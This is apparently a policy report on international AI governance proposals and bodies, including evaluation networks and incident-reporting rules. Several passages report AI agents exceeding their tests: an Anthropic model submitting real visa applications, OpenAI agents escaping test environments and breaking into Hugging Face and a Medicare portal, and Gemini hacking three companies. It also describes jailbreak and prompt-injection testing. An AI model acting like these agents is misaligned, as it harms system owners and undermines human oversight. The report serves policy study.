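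Whether a country bothers to join depends on how much of its trade is at stake. Suppose that proper regulation would cost it $200 million a year, and that it makes a profit of $500 million a year by exporting products made with AI. (Both figures are invented.) If members buy a share *s* of those exports, exclusion would cost $500 million × *s*, so joining pays when

*s* > 200 ÷ 500 = 40%

Below 40%, the country does better by staying out, and its lax rules may attract companies that dislike regulation. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major players could start the scheme, but by this calculation those players would have to be very large. The United States and China would also be the hardest countries to persuade, because their companies can sell so much at home.

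### Lessons from airlines and banks

The Carnegie Endowment complained in 2024 that people who propose models from other fields seldom examine in detail whether those models fit AI. Trager and colleagues rely mostly on three such models: the International Maritime Organization, whose audits help ports decide which ships to detain; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing.

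| | ICAO | FATF |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A treaty that 52 governments negotiated in little more than a month in 1944 | A decision of the G7 in 1989, without a treaty |
| What it audits | How well a country oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic control | A country's laws, and whether officials carry them out |
| What it publishes | Each country's level of compliance | "Grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls |
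| Who acts on a failure | Other countries, which can restrict flights | Other countries and banks, which treat listed countries with more caution |
| Record that Trager and colleagues cite | 41 accidents in 1944, 23 in 2019 | 36% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2012, 76% in 2022 |

Airlines carried thousands of times more passengers in 2019 than in 1944, but engines, navigation and weather forecasting also improved enormously, so it's hard to know how much ICAO contributed. The FATF figure measures how many countries adopted the recommended rules, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. An AI certificate would likewise show that a country had a competent regulator, but not whether the models were safe.

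There is better evidence that governments respond to the penalties. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico no longer met ICAO's standards, and stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. Countries can also act quickly when they are worried about safety. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh within days of the crash of a Russian airliner that had taken off there.

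AI is harder to stop at a border than a plane, which officials can turn away at the airport, because anyone can download a published model. A ban on goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries would be even harder to apply, because a customs officer can't tell whether a designer in one of those countries used a chatbot to design part of a washing machine. The ban on chip exports looks much more practical, because so few companies make the best chips.

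Aviation also had an easier political start because the great powers all wanted safe flights and gained little from watching each other's airline inspectors. Trager and colleagues admit that, in AI, some governments might use the organisation to spy on their rivals' companies or hold them back. Their plan also exempts AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. They defend this by arguing that arms control is slow and that private companies do most of the leading work, citing estimates that American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with $3 billion from the federal government. Still, a government could easily use the exemption to shield a dangerous project by moving it to the defence ministry.

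### Four bodies with separate jobs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among four organisations. Trager is also a co-author, and several of the others worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies the proposals would affect. Even so, the paper is unusually frank about what could go wrong.

The Commission on Frontier AI described by Ho and colleagues would assess the capabilities and dangers of advanced AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They doubt that it would have enough evidence. A recent assessment by the climate panel drew on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. With so little established science, governments could more easily push the experts towards convenient conclusions. Smaller and less official panels might do better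 because they could keep up with the technology.

The Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. It is the body most like the one in the certification plan. Countries would need a reason to join, and international standards usually take a long time to write. The organisation would also have to decide which systems were dangerous enough to cover while last year's most advanced models were already in wide use.

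The proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI for poorer countries, much as Gavi does with vaccines. But a hospital with an unreliable internet connection and no trained staff would gain little from a better model, so the Collaborative would also have to spend heavily on education and infrastructure. The more capable the shared systems were, the more damage people could do by misusing them. Ho and colleagues are unsure whether any system could be powerful enough to make the world more stable and still be safe to share.

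The AI Safety Project would resemble CERN, with a large staff of researchers, plenty of computing power and access to companies' models. It might draw those researchers away from the companies building the risky systems. Companies might also refuse access, because an outsider who can study a model closely may be able to copy it. Ho and colleagues suggest giving researchers only the access they need. Researchers designing a safety test can often use the same interface as customers, but those studying a model's internal workings need the model itself, though not necessarily the newest one.

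An advantage of having four bodies is that governments could create the ones they agree on without waiting for the rest. This is also a danger, because they could easily create a commission and a research centre but never the organisation that sets limits.

### Small tasks or a small subject

In *Start small but think big*, Gulati (2024) proposes a single organisation that would take on several of these jobs in stages. It would begin by publishing authoritative information about AI and helping poorer countries write their own rules. Few governments are likely to object to either. It would also be able to expand into making and enforcing global norms when the need arose. Gulati thinks the organisation would have almost no chance of succeeding without the private sector, and that governments should start now because institutions take so long to build.

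The difficulty is deciding when the need has arisen. If the founding agreement lets a majority of members activate the enforcement powers, countries that fear those powers will object at the beginning, and the organisation will no longer start small. If activation requires every member's consent, any one of them can block it.

Bayer (2026), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, proposes limiting the organisation's subject rather than its powers. It would deal only with AI catastrophes, leaving out privacy, bias and competition, on which countries disagree, though it could add groups on ethics or human rights later. States, companies, researchers and civil society would take part, and an emergency team could meet within hours. The European Union would start the organisation, because Bayer considers the EU more widely trusted than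 the United States or China. The American government may not agree, since EU law allows the Commission to fine American AI companies.

Most businesses use the strongest models through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Bayer proposes a new method of enforcement, in which the organisation would license these connections and keep a central register of them, perhaps under a special internet domain, ".aiapi". The organisation could remove anyone who broke the rules from the register, have their access keys revoked or put them on a public blacklist. Bayer argues that this would work without a treaty or pressure from governments.

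It might work well against a customer who misuses a model, because the developer can cut that customer off in minutes. It would work much less well against the developer, who controls the connections. If OpenAI or Google ignored an order to close one, the organisation would have to ask a government to step in, which is what Bayer hoped to avoid. She accepts that people could also get round the register with unregistered or private connections. An even larger gap is that the register doesn't cover what companies do with their own models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a register of customers' connections would not have stopped them.

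### Can governments strengthen a weak body later?

Erdélyi and Goldsmith cite world trade as an example of an informal arrangement that became a formal one. In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) as a stopgap until a trade organisation could open. The US Congress would not approve the organisation, so it never opened, and GATT carried on with a small secretariat and a weak system for settling disputes. A panel could rule that a country had broken the agreement, but the ruling took effect only if every member, including that country, accepted it.

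The World Trade Organization replaced this arrangement in 1995 and reversed the rule, so that a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, rejected it. Trager and colleagues recommend the same default, in which the penalty goes ahead if nobody acts. The change made a weak body much stronger, but it took 47 years. It was partly undone in December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that lost a case could once again hold up the ruling by filing an appeal, because the appeals body could not hear it.

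The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has never had inspectors. It came into force in 1975 and banned biological weapons completely. The Soviet Union had helped to write it, but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme in breach of it. Members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Ho and colleagues mention the convention as a warning that talks about verification often fail.

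Neither case is a perfect test of starting with soft law, because both agreements were binding from the beginning, though they lacked a strong third party to enforce them. An AI forum that issued only recommendations would start further from binding, enforced rules than they did.

The two cases differ in how easily members could detect violations and how much a country could lose by not cooperating. Exporters notice a higher tariff almost immediately, and a country that broke the trade rules risked losing sales abroad. A weapons laboratory is easy to hide, and a country lost no trade by refusing inspections. AI work is also easy to hide, but governments could recreate some of the trade system's incentives by making access to chips and markets conditional on membership. Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties which found that those with trade or finance provisions were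 the most likely to achieve their aims.

Governments can also agree on general terms first and plan from the start to negotiate detailed rules later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines framework conventions for AI, which follow this design. The ozone treaties worked this way and moved much faster than GATT. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on any chemical, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later, along with restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. By then scientists had found the hole in the ozone layer, and manufacturers were developing substitutes for the chemicals that caused it. Nobody has a comparable substitute for frontier AI, which makes it more important that membership benefit governments from the start. A government would lose little by leaving a forum that only publishes advice.

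## What international AI bodies have governments agreed to create?

The international AI bodies that governments have set up are much weaker than most of those proposed. The UN has a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI. China has founded an organisation in Shanghai, and nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of institutes that test AI models. None of these bodies has the power to inspect a data centre, fine a company or block the release of a model.

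| | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue | World AI Cooperation Organization | Network of national institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts | Governments, with companies, academics and campaigners taking part | 37 signatories by August 2026 | Institutes from nine countries and the EU |
| Main work | A yearly report | A yearly meeting of up to two days | Training, sharing technology, aligning rules | Better methods for testing AI |
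| Money | Existing UN resources and donations | Existing UN resources and donations | Dues, donations and paid projects | Members' own budgets |
| Can it set a threshold? | No | No | Perhaps, as a common standard | No, but it can recommend how to measure |
| Can it inspect? | No | No | No | No, though some members test models by agreement with companies |
| Can it impose sanctions? | No | No | No | No |

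### A climate panel for AI

In October 2023, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The paper's seven authors included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The panel would study only what AI could do, how fast it was improving and what dangers followed. It would have no power to regulate. It would rely on agreed metrics where they existed and help produce them where they didn't. It would also protect companies' secrets so that companies would be willing to share detailed information.

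The following month, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Britain commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio led it and had full editorial control. By 2024 the UN was planning a report of its own, and *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argued that the world needed both. It proposed that the UN run a broad, slow process like that of the IPCC, whose report summaries are approved line by line by representatives of 195 governments. This approval makes governments more likely to accept the findings, but a full report usually takes five to seven years. Independent scientists would therefore write a separate, yearly report on advanced AI alone. The paper warned that a purely scientific process inside the UN might dilute its statements about risk without winning much political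 support.

In April 2025, the Oxford paper *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a single body meant to combine speed with political support. A council of 40 governments would sit above a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. The council could change the wording of the experts' report only by a two-thirds vote (27 of the 40 if all voted). A government that lost the vote could add a footnote of dissent but could not delay the report. One of four working groups would define risk and suggest possible thresholds.

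The resolution that created the panel in August 2025 kept the 40 seats but gave them to individual experts. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) does not let governments edit the report, although the General Assembly appoints the experts from a list that the Secretary-General recommends. The experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China can have at most four of the 40 seats between them. The panel does not cover military AI.

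The panel summarises existing research and does no testing itself. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and a suggestion that experts propose thresholds was dropped. The panel can therefore report how often models help with cyberattacks, but it cannot tell governments what rate is too high. It also has no right to see companies' unpublished results, which contain much of the newest evidence.

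### The panel's first report

The panel released a preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say the report stressed an urgent need for guardrails and presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. They are sympathetic to the panel, since their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposed an international panel in 2023. By their account, the report covers much more than Suleyman and colleagues intended for their proposed safety panel. In its first thematic brief, on AI agents, the panel came close to prescribing policy by calling for stronger safeguards.

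Some critics doubt that the panel is independent. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) links to one article whose title says that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. Under the founding rules, candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so, but a conflict of interest does not bar anybody from serving. Employees of AI companies and ministries could therefore sit on the panel, whereas Morse and colleagues would have kept both groups off their main committee. Companies may also donate to the panel's work, but the UN must publish the donations.

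A complete ban on industry would also exclude company researchers, who know the most about unreleased models. For that reason, Morse and colleagues proposed allowing up to three people with industry ties in each working group. Disclosure is a reasonable compromise if the panel then publishes findings that its donors and the larger governments dislike, but a single preliminary report is too little to judge whether it will.

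### Two days in Geneva

The panel presents its report each year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. The first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 1,000 other organisations and over 3,000 participants. A five-minute speech from every delegation would have taken more than 13 hours in total. Governments can use a meeting of this size to find where they agree, but they have little time to negotiate. The Dialogue's formal product is a summary by the two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

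António Guterres made most of the concrete announcements in Geneva, including a child safety pledge, a fund for AI, a network to help countries build AI skills, and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. Around the same time, the International Telecommunication Union launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose 40-odd founding members include people from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. At its first meeting, the commission called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI. Its recommendations are not binding.

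### China's organisation in Shanghai

Ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it a year earlier. Guterres attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is nevertheless independent of the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

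Eight more countries had joined by August, bringing the total to 37, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC counts 16 members in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Georgia and Serbia. The United States, India, Japan and all EU member states had not joined. WAICO was still settling its leadership in August, and it is unclear whether any country had ratified the agreement by December.

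The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, worries about what could happen if WAICO opened with three members. Members are supposed to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided two-thirds of the members attend. With three members, two could hold a meeting. Magliveras concludes that one vote could carry a decision, but two-thirds of two is more than one, so both would have to agree. Two governments could still set the early direction of an organisation that 37 had signed up to.

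The functions Magliveras lists for WAICO are mostly about development. It will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source software, and align members' strategies, rules and technical standards. It covers civilian AI only. Members will pay dues on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, and companies and individuals can also contribute money if WAICO's Council approves. The list includes no inspections or penalties. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce binding rules. It could conceivably agree on a threshold as a technical standard, but without inspectors it would have to rely on its members to apply it.

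Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes WAICO as part of a Chinese attempt to write the world's AI rules with the support of poorer countries. China has promised these countries about 5,000 training opportunities. Its companies also offer cheap, capable models that anyone can download, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out just before the ceremony. A supplier can stop publishing new versions, though it can't take back copies already downloaded. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese officials have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Restricting downloads would weaken China's main attraction for the countries it wants to recruit.

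European researchers interpret WAICO differently. SESEC asks whether members with limited technology of their own will simply adopt Chinese standards. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, suggests that people pay too much attention to the standards, which are only one part of WAICO's work. Joining does not necessarily mean siding with China. Kenya, for example, signed the agreement in July and also belongs to the network of institutes that includes the United States.

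### Three joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to international work on metrics. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but not China.

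The members have published three joint tests. American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. In early 2025, Singapore led a test of whether models stay safe in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Each full set had about 700 prompts, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

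Human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Both models generally did slightly worse in languages other than English. They did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models answered only about half of them acceptably.

The institutes also had a third AI model grade the answers, to see whether it could replace the human reviewers. Its grades differed from theirs on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In the most common disagreement, a model had given a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway, and the grading model had accepted the answer because of the warning.

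This is a serious problem for the ceiling of one harmful answer in ten thousand. Testing it takes about 30,000 answers, far too many for people to grade by hand, and the ceiling allows only about three harmful ones. A judge that disagreed with people 5% of the time would leave 1,500 grades in dispute. A model that refused almost everything would cause fewer disagreements, because a plain refusal is easy to grade, but disagreements would have to become several hundred times rarer.

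Translation also changed what some prompts measured. One prompt used T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as an example of copyright violation. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping with the request would be legal there. An international threshold for "illegal help" would have to specify which country's law applies.

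A third test, in July 2025, examined AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the testers decided whether an agent had passed. For example, a user might ask an agent to read a file in which somebody has hidden an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it reads the file and ignores the instruction. It fails if it sends the money or refuses to read the file, because otherwise an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

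Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that AI judges were again unreliable in this test, especially in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They also report that the institutes leading each test ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three. The records don't show whether either country wanted to. A government that cannot run a test has to take another government's word for the result, which verification is supposed to avoid.

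The United States did not take part in the third test, and Adan and colleagues found no later test. The network has since turned to written guidance, and its members completed their first best-practice document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document, summarised in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), explains how to choose a test, make results comparable and get the best performance out of a model. Following it is voluntary, but if evaluators do, a company will find it harder to get a low score by supplying poor tools.

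### Why governments stopped at evidence and advice

The United States has the most to lose from an international body with real authority, because so many of the leading AI companies are American. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that a larger role for the UN would require persuading the American government and then its allies, which he called "an extremely uphill task". The United States has been more willing to work on technical methods. It hosted the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and in February its standards agency, NIST (2026), said the American institute would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests.

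China is more enthusiastic about international bodies, but WAICO, the one it founded, emphasises national sovereignty and development. Xi Jinping called at its launch for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. Chatham House observes that in China, human control effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. None of WAICO's published functions would give foreigners a say over Chinese laboratories.

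Most other countries have no frontier models to regulate and worry more about being left out. Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that many low-income countries, as well as China and France, cared more about missing the benefits of AI than about the risks of the most advanced systems. Ireland's representative complained that the interim version of Bengio's report was too negative. Countries without frontier models have much more reason to use their influence to get training, computing power and access to models than to set up an inspectorate for companies in California.

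The General Assembly adopted its resolution without a vote, after months of negotiation. A text that nobody opposes can contain only what the least willing government will accept, and governments accept reports much more readily than inspections. Under the resolution, the UN is to support both bodies from existing resources, so governments did not have to provide new money.

### First step or substitute

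Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, welcomed the resolution as a substantive step at a time when governments seldom agree on anything. Pouget and colleagues point out that shared science came before progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, which is the best reason to think the resolution could lead further.

Oweke doubts that the UN's work will change much in the short run. The digital-rights lawyer Nighat Dad told Stokel-Walker that only a handful of companies, and the few governments that host them, can slow AI down. Magliveras thinks the UN's current efforts cannot lead to binding rules. Companies deserve some of the blame too. Oweke says they keep urging governments to act together but have not taken part in any meaningful way when the UN discusses AI.

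Scientific agreement can lead to a treaty quickly. The IPCC published its first report on climate change in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later. But the convention contained no binding limits, so the world's carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since then. The AI panel may help governments agree on what the danger is, but they would still have to negotiate limits and penalties separately.

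Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that the UN take on a more modest task next, detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them so that each country does not have to build its own warning system. This would need no inspectors and would give the panel newer evidence than published papers can.

The General Assembly can review both UN bodies during its 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. Before then, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which will be held in New York in 2027, must consult governments and try to agree on priorities. Oweke sees the review as the only scheduled chance to give the panel and the Dialogue more power, although any government can propose a new resolution sooner. The Assembly could also decide not to continue the two bodies.

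## What would a governance coordination committee do?

As more organisations help govern AI, somebody has to notice when their rules conflict or leave a danger uncovered. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Wendell Wallach, a bioethics scholar at Yale, proposed a small committee to do this in 2013 and developed the idea over the next five years. They compare it to the conductor of an orchestra, who plays no instrument but keeps the players together. Unlike a conductor, the committee would be coordinating organisations that had not agreed to follow it.

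### Finding gaps and filling them

Much of the committee's work would be clerical. It would keep one public collection of the laws, codes, standards and proposals for a technology, along with other people's research on the technology's risks. It could pay outsiders to review what is known. Its staff would search the collection for rules that overlap or contradict each other, and for dangers that no rule covers. Journalists could ask the committee whether an alarming story was true.

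Getting somebody to fill a gap is harder. The 2015 article in Issues in Science and Technology gives the example of drones, where a committee might notice that the Federal Aviation Administration was not going to deal with privacy and surveillance, and then help industry, legislators and campaigners work out who would oversee them and who would pay.

The committee would try the mildest remedies first. In the slides for their 2013 talk, Marchant and Wallach described it as "Mandated to avoid regulation where possible". By 2018, they wanted it to start with engineering fixes and changes in social norms, then try codes and standards, and ask for a law only if all of these failed. They thought this order would let the committee warn an industry that the alternative to a voluntary code was a slower and more bureaucratic law, and would make legislators more likely to trust the committee if it did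 ask for a law, because it would already have tried everything else.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, already helps with some disputes of this kind. It typically gathers 12 to 20 experts with no direct stake in the question, who meet for a year or two, partly in private, and write a report they can all accept. The coordination committee, by contrast, would work openly with those who do have a stake, sometimes hundreds of organisations, and would not expect them to agree on everything. Each technology would have its own committee, and the committees would share information through a council.

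### An AI agent on the wrong computer

Suppose a committee for AI had existed in 2026, when companies were testing agents that could use websites and other software by themselves. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications before Anthropic reported the problem to the government.

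*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes more serious cases. An OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment.

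The committee's staff would first list the rules that might apply.

| Rule | What it covers | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", which developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Break-ins that injure nobody |
| New York and Illinois laws, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents, within 72 hours | The same break-ins |
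| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents", without undue delay | Possibly break-ins without injury or serious damage |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without authorisation | Break-ins that no person intended |
| Practices from three US agencies, October 2026 | How to prepare for incidents and respond to them | Companies that ignore them, since they are voluntary |

Existing rules on AI incidents have gaps. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials decided that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

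The reporting laws also mainly require developers to notify governments. If a developer's agent breaks into someone's computers, none of the rules in the table clearly requires the developer to tell the owner, although the owner probably needs to know first. The committee would look for gaps like this.

Its staff would then ask whether engineers could solve the problem. Cutting the test off from the internet would have stopped the visa applications. But OpenAI's agents escaped their closed test environments before reaching Hugging Face, and some tests need a live connection, so the committee would also want a code of conduct.

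To write one, it would invite developers, companies that own websites, state and federal regulators, and insurers. It would have to invite the testing laboratories as well, because a code for developers alone might not cover what happened with Gemini. Website owners would want to hear quickly and see the records of what the agent did. Developers would worry about handing evidence to people who might sue them. A plausible compromise is that the developer or laboratory contacts the owner within 72 hours and shares preliminary findings, while the owner agrees to keep details of the model confidential. (These terms are invented.)

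Other organisations could then press companies to follow the code. The Federal Trade Commission could act against any company that publicly signed the code and then violated it. Government departments could buy only from signatories, much as many large customers require their suppliers to meet ISO 9000, an international standard for quality management. Insurers could make following the code a condition of cover. Wallach and Marchant report that insurers already do something similar with nanotechnology, having learned from asbestos how expensive an unknown risk can become.

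Suppose five large developers sign the code and a sixth refuses. The Federal Trade Commission cannot accuse the sixth of breaking a promise, because it made none. The committee can publicise the refusal and ask government buyers and insurers to respond, but this will achieve little if the company sells mostly to private customers and can pay for its own accidents. The committee can then recommend a law, but if the legislature does nothing, the process stops there. The five signatories may also begin to question bearing a cost that their rival has avoided, so one refusal could lead them to abandon the code.

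A regulator could also stop the process. If the code depended on California changing its definition of an incident, the committee could only ask the state to do so, and the committee's designers insisted that it not take over the authority of existing agencies.

### Who would pay, and why would anyone listen?

Marchant and Wallach raised most of the practical objections themselves. In 2013 they listed open issues that included funding, accountability and who would choose the members, and ended the list by asking whether the plan was "hopelessly naive". Two years later they still had only preliminary answers.

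One of their funding models was the Health Effects Institute, which receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. They also described making industry money less suspect by having neutral experts decide how to spend it. Mobile phone companies had paid for safety research in this way.

Industry fees have caused trouble before. The closest precedent for the committee was the International Council on Nanotechnology, which ran a database of studies on the risks of nanomaterials and an online guide to handling them. It depended mainly on membership fees of $50,000 a year from companies, and some campaign groups were reluctant to take part as a result. At the same price, a coordination committee that spent $2 million a year would need 40 paying companies. If six large AI companies paid for everything, each would owe about $333,000, and the committee would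 lose a sixth of its budget whenever it offended one of them badly enough. (The budget is invented.)

The nanotechnology council was no longer active by 2015. Two other bodies that had done some coordinating, the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, each lasted about six years. This is a poor record, because the main asset of such an organisation is supposed to be a reputation built up over time.

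The committee would also face a circular problem, because people would listen to it only if it had influence, which it could gain only if they listened. Marchant and Wallach hoped that respected retired leaders from business, government, the armed forces or universities would take it on as a personal mission. A steering committee would include officials, companies, campaigners, scientists and members of the public. Marchant and Wallach left the number of staff open because it would depend on funding. Famous founders could probably arrange the first meetings, but after that the committee would need to show that it had found gaps others had missed.

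They recommended starting with a pilot in AI and robotics or in synthetic biology, which designs new organisms or alters existing ones. Both fields were fairly new in 2015, with few rules and no entrenched camps. They thought the argument over genetically modified food, by contrast, had already become too bitter for a committee to do much good. By these criteria, AI is a worse candidate today because it has more laws, more lobbyists and angrier opponents than in 2015, although a committee would also have far more to coordinate.

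### Bargaining with the biggest companies

A committee that cannot compel anyone has to bargain, and the parties have unequal power. The code on break-ins would lose much of its value if a leading AI company left the talks, but hardly anyone would notice if the owner of a hacked website left. Large companies can also afford to send lawyers to every meeting. The code is therefore likely to end up close to what the biggest developers will accept.

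The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* raises a similar worry about an industry standards body: "Whoever sets the safety standards sets the terms of debate." It expects that AI companies, left to themselves, would measure dangerous capabilities and how well they control their models. Security officials would probably care more about whether a model could produce classified insights, and campaigners about leaks of personal information. A coordination committee would at least include all these people, but being included does not give them a veto.

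A weak code could be worse than none because, as Wallach and Marchant point out, following a private standard can be a partial defence in court. Suppose the talks on break-ins set a two-month deadline for reporting them instead of 72 hours. A developer that kept quiet about a break-in for seven weeks could then tell a judge that it had followed the recognised code.

Supporters of soft law reply that governments can make it binding later, as has happened with AI safety frameworks. At Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish these frameworks, and a year later California's SB 53 required the largest developers to do so. A voluntary code gives legislators a text that companies have already tried out. It also gives the companies that follow it a reason to support a law that would bind their competitors too.

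But legislators who copy a text can also copy its weaknesses. New York and Illinois shortened California's reporting deadline but kept essentially the same narrow definition of an incident. A company also has less reason to accept a demanding code if it doubts that a law will follow. The reply is therefore most convincing when a legislature is visibly ready to act, but the committee is least necessary then.

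### Prague, the G20 and four registries

The AI pilot soon became international. The Building Global Infrastructure project began in spring 2016 to set up a global committee alongside national and regional ones, such as one for the Arab countries. The global committee would identify good practice, which would especially help countries that could not afford to develop their own rules. Regional committees could adapt this practice to local conditions.

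Wallach and Marchant proposed a Global Congress as the first step. It would meet in a fairly neutral country and focus on one subject, AI systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. Delegates would write provisional guidelines on when such systems were acceptable, what tests they had to pass, and where they should never be used, and would revise the guidelines after a few years. Much of the earlier work on AI ethics had come from North America and Europe, so the meeting would also give other regions a chance to change that work.

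This plan became the International Congress for the Governance of AI, scheduled for Prague in April 2020. The organisers postponed it because of the pandemic, and the project did not produce a permanent global committee.

Later in 2020 Wallach, Thorsten Jelinek and Danil Kerimi proposed that the G20 set up a coordinating committee instead, but the G20 did not create it. The committee would have solved some of the original problems. Because the G20's members include the United States, China and the EU, it would have had powerful sponsors from the start and would not have needed to build a reputation from nothing. But it would have depended on the agreement of governments that compete over AI.

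In 2023 the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, where Wallach then worked, and the engineering association IEEE published a framework that included a Global AI Observatory. The observatory would keep four registries. One would record accidents and other harmful incidents, such as the break-in at Medicare's portal. Another would list new and expected uses of AI, such as agents that fill in government forms. A third would track the history of each system, including its tests, its updates and the experience of countries that had used it. This history would help governments that cannot test models themselves. The last would record where data, code and models came from.

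The observatory seems to have remained a proposal, although other organisations do parts of its work. The OECD monitors AI incidents through news reports, and the UN's scientific panel publishes a yearly review of research. News reports are a weak basis for a registry because they miss whatever companies keep quiet. Google, for example, made its disclosure about Gemini only after a journalist had found out.

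### The Super Intelligence Force

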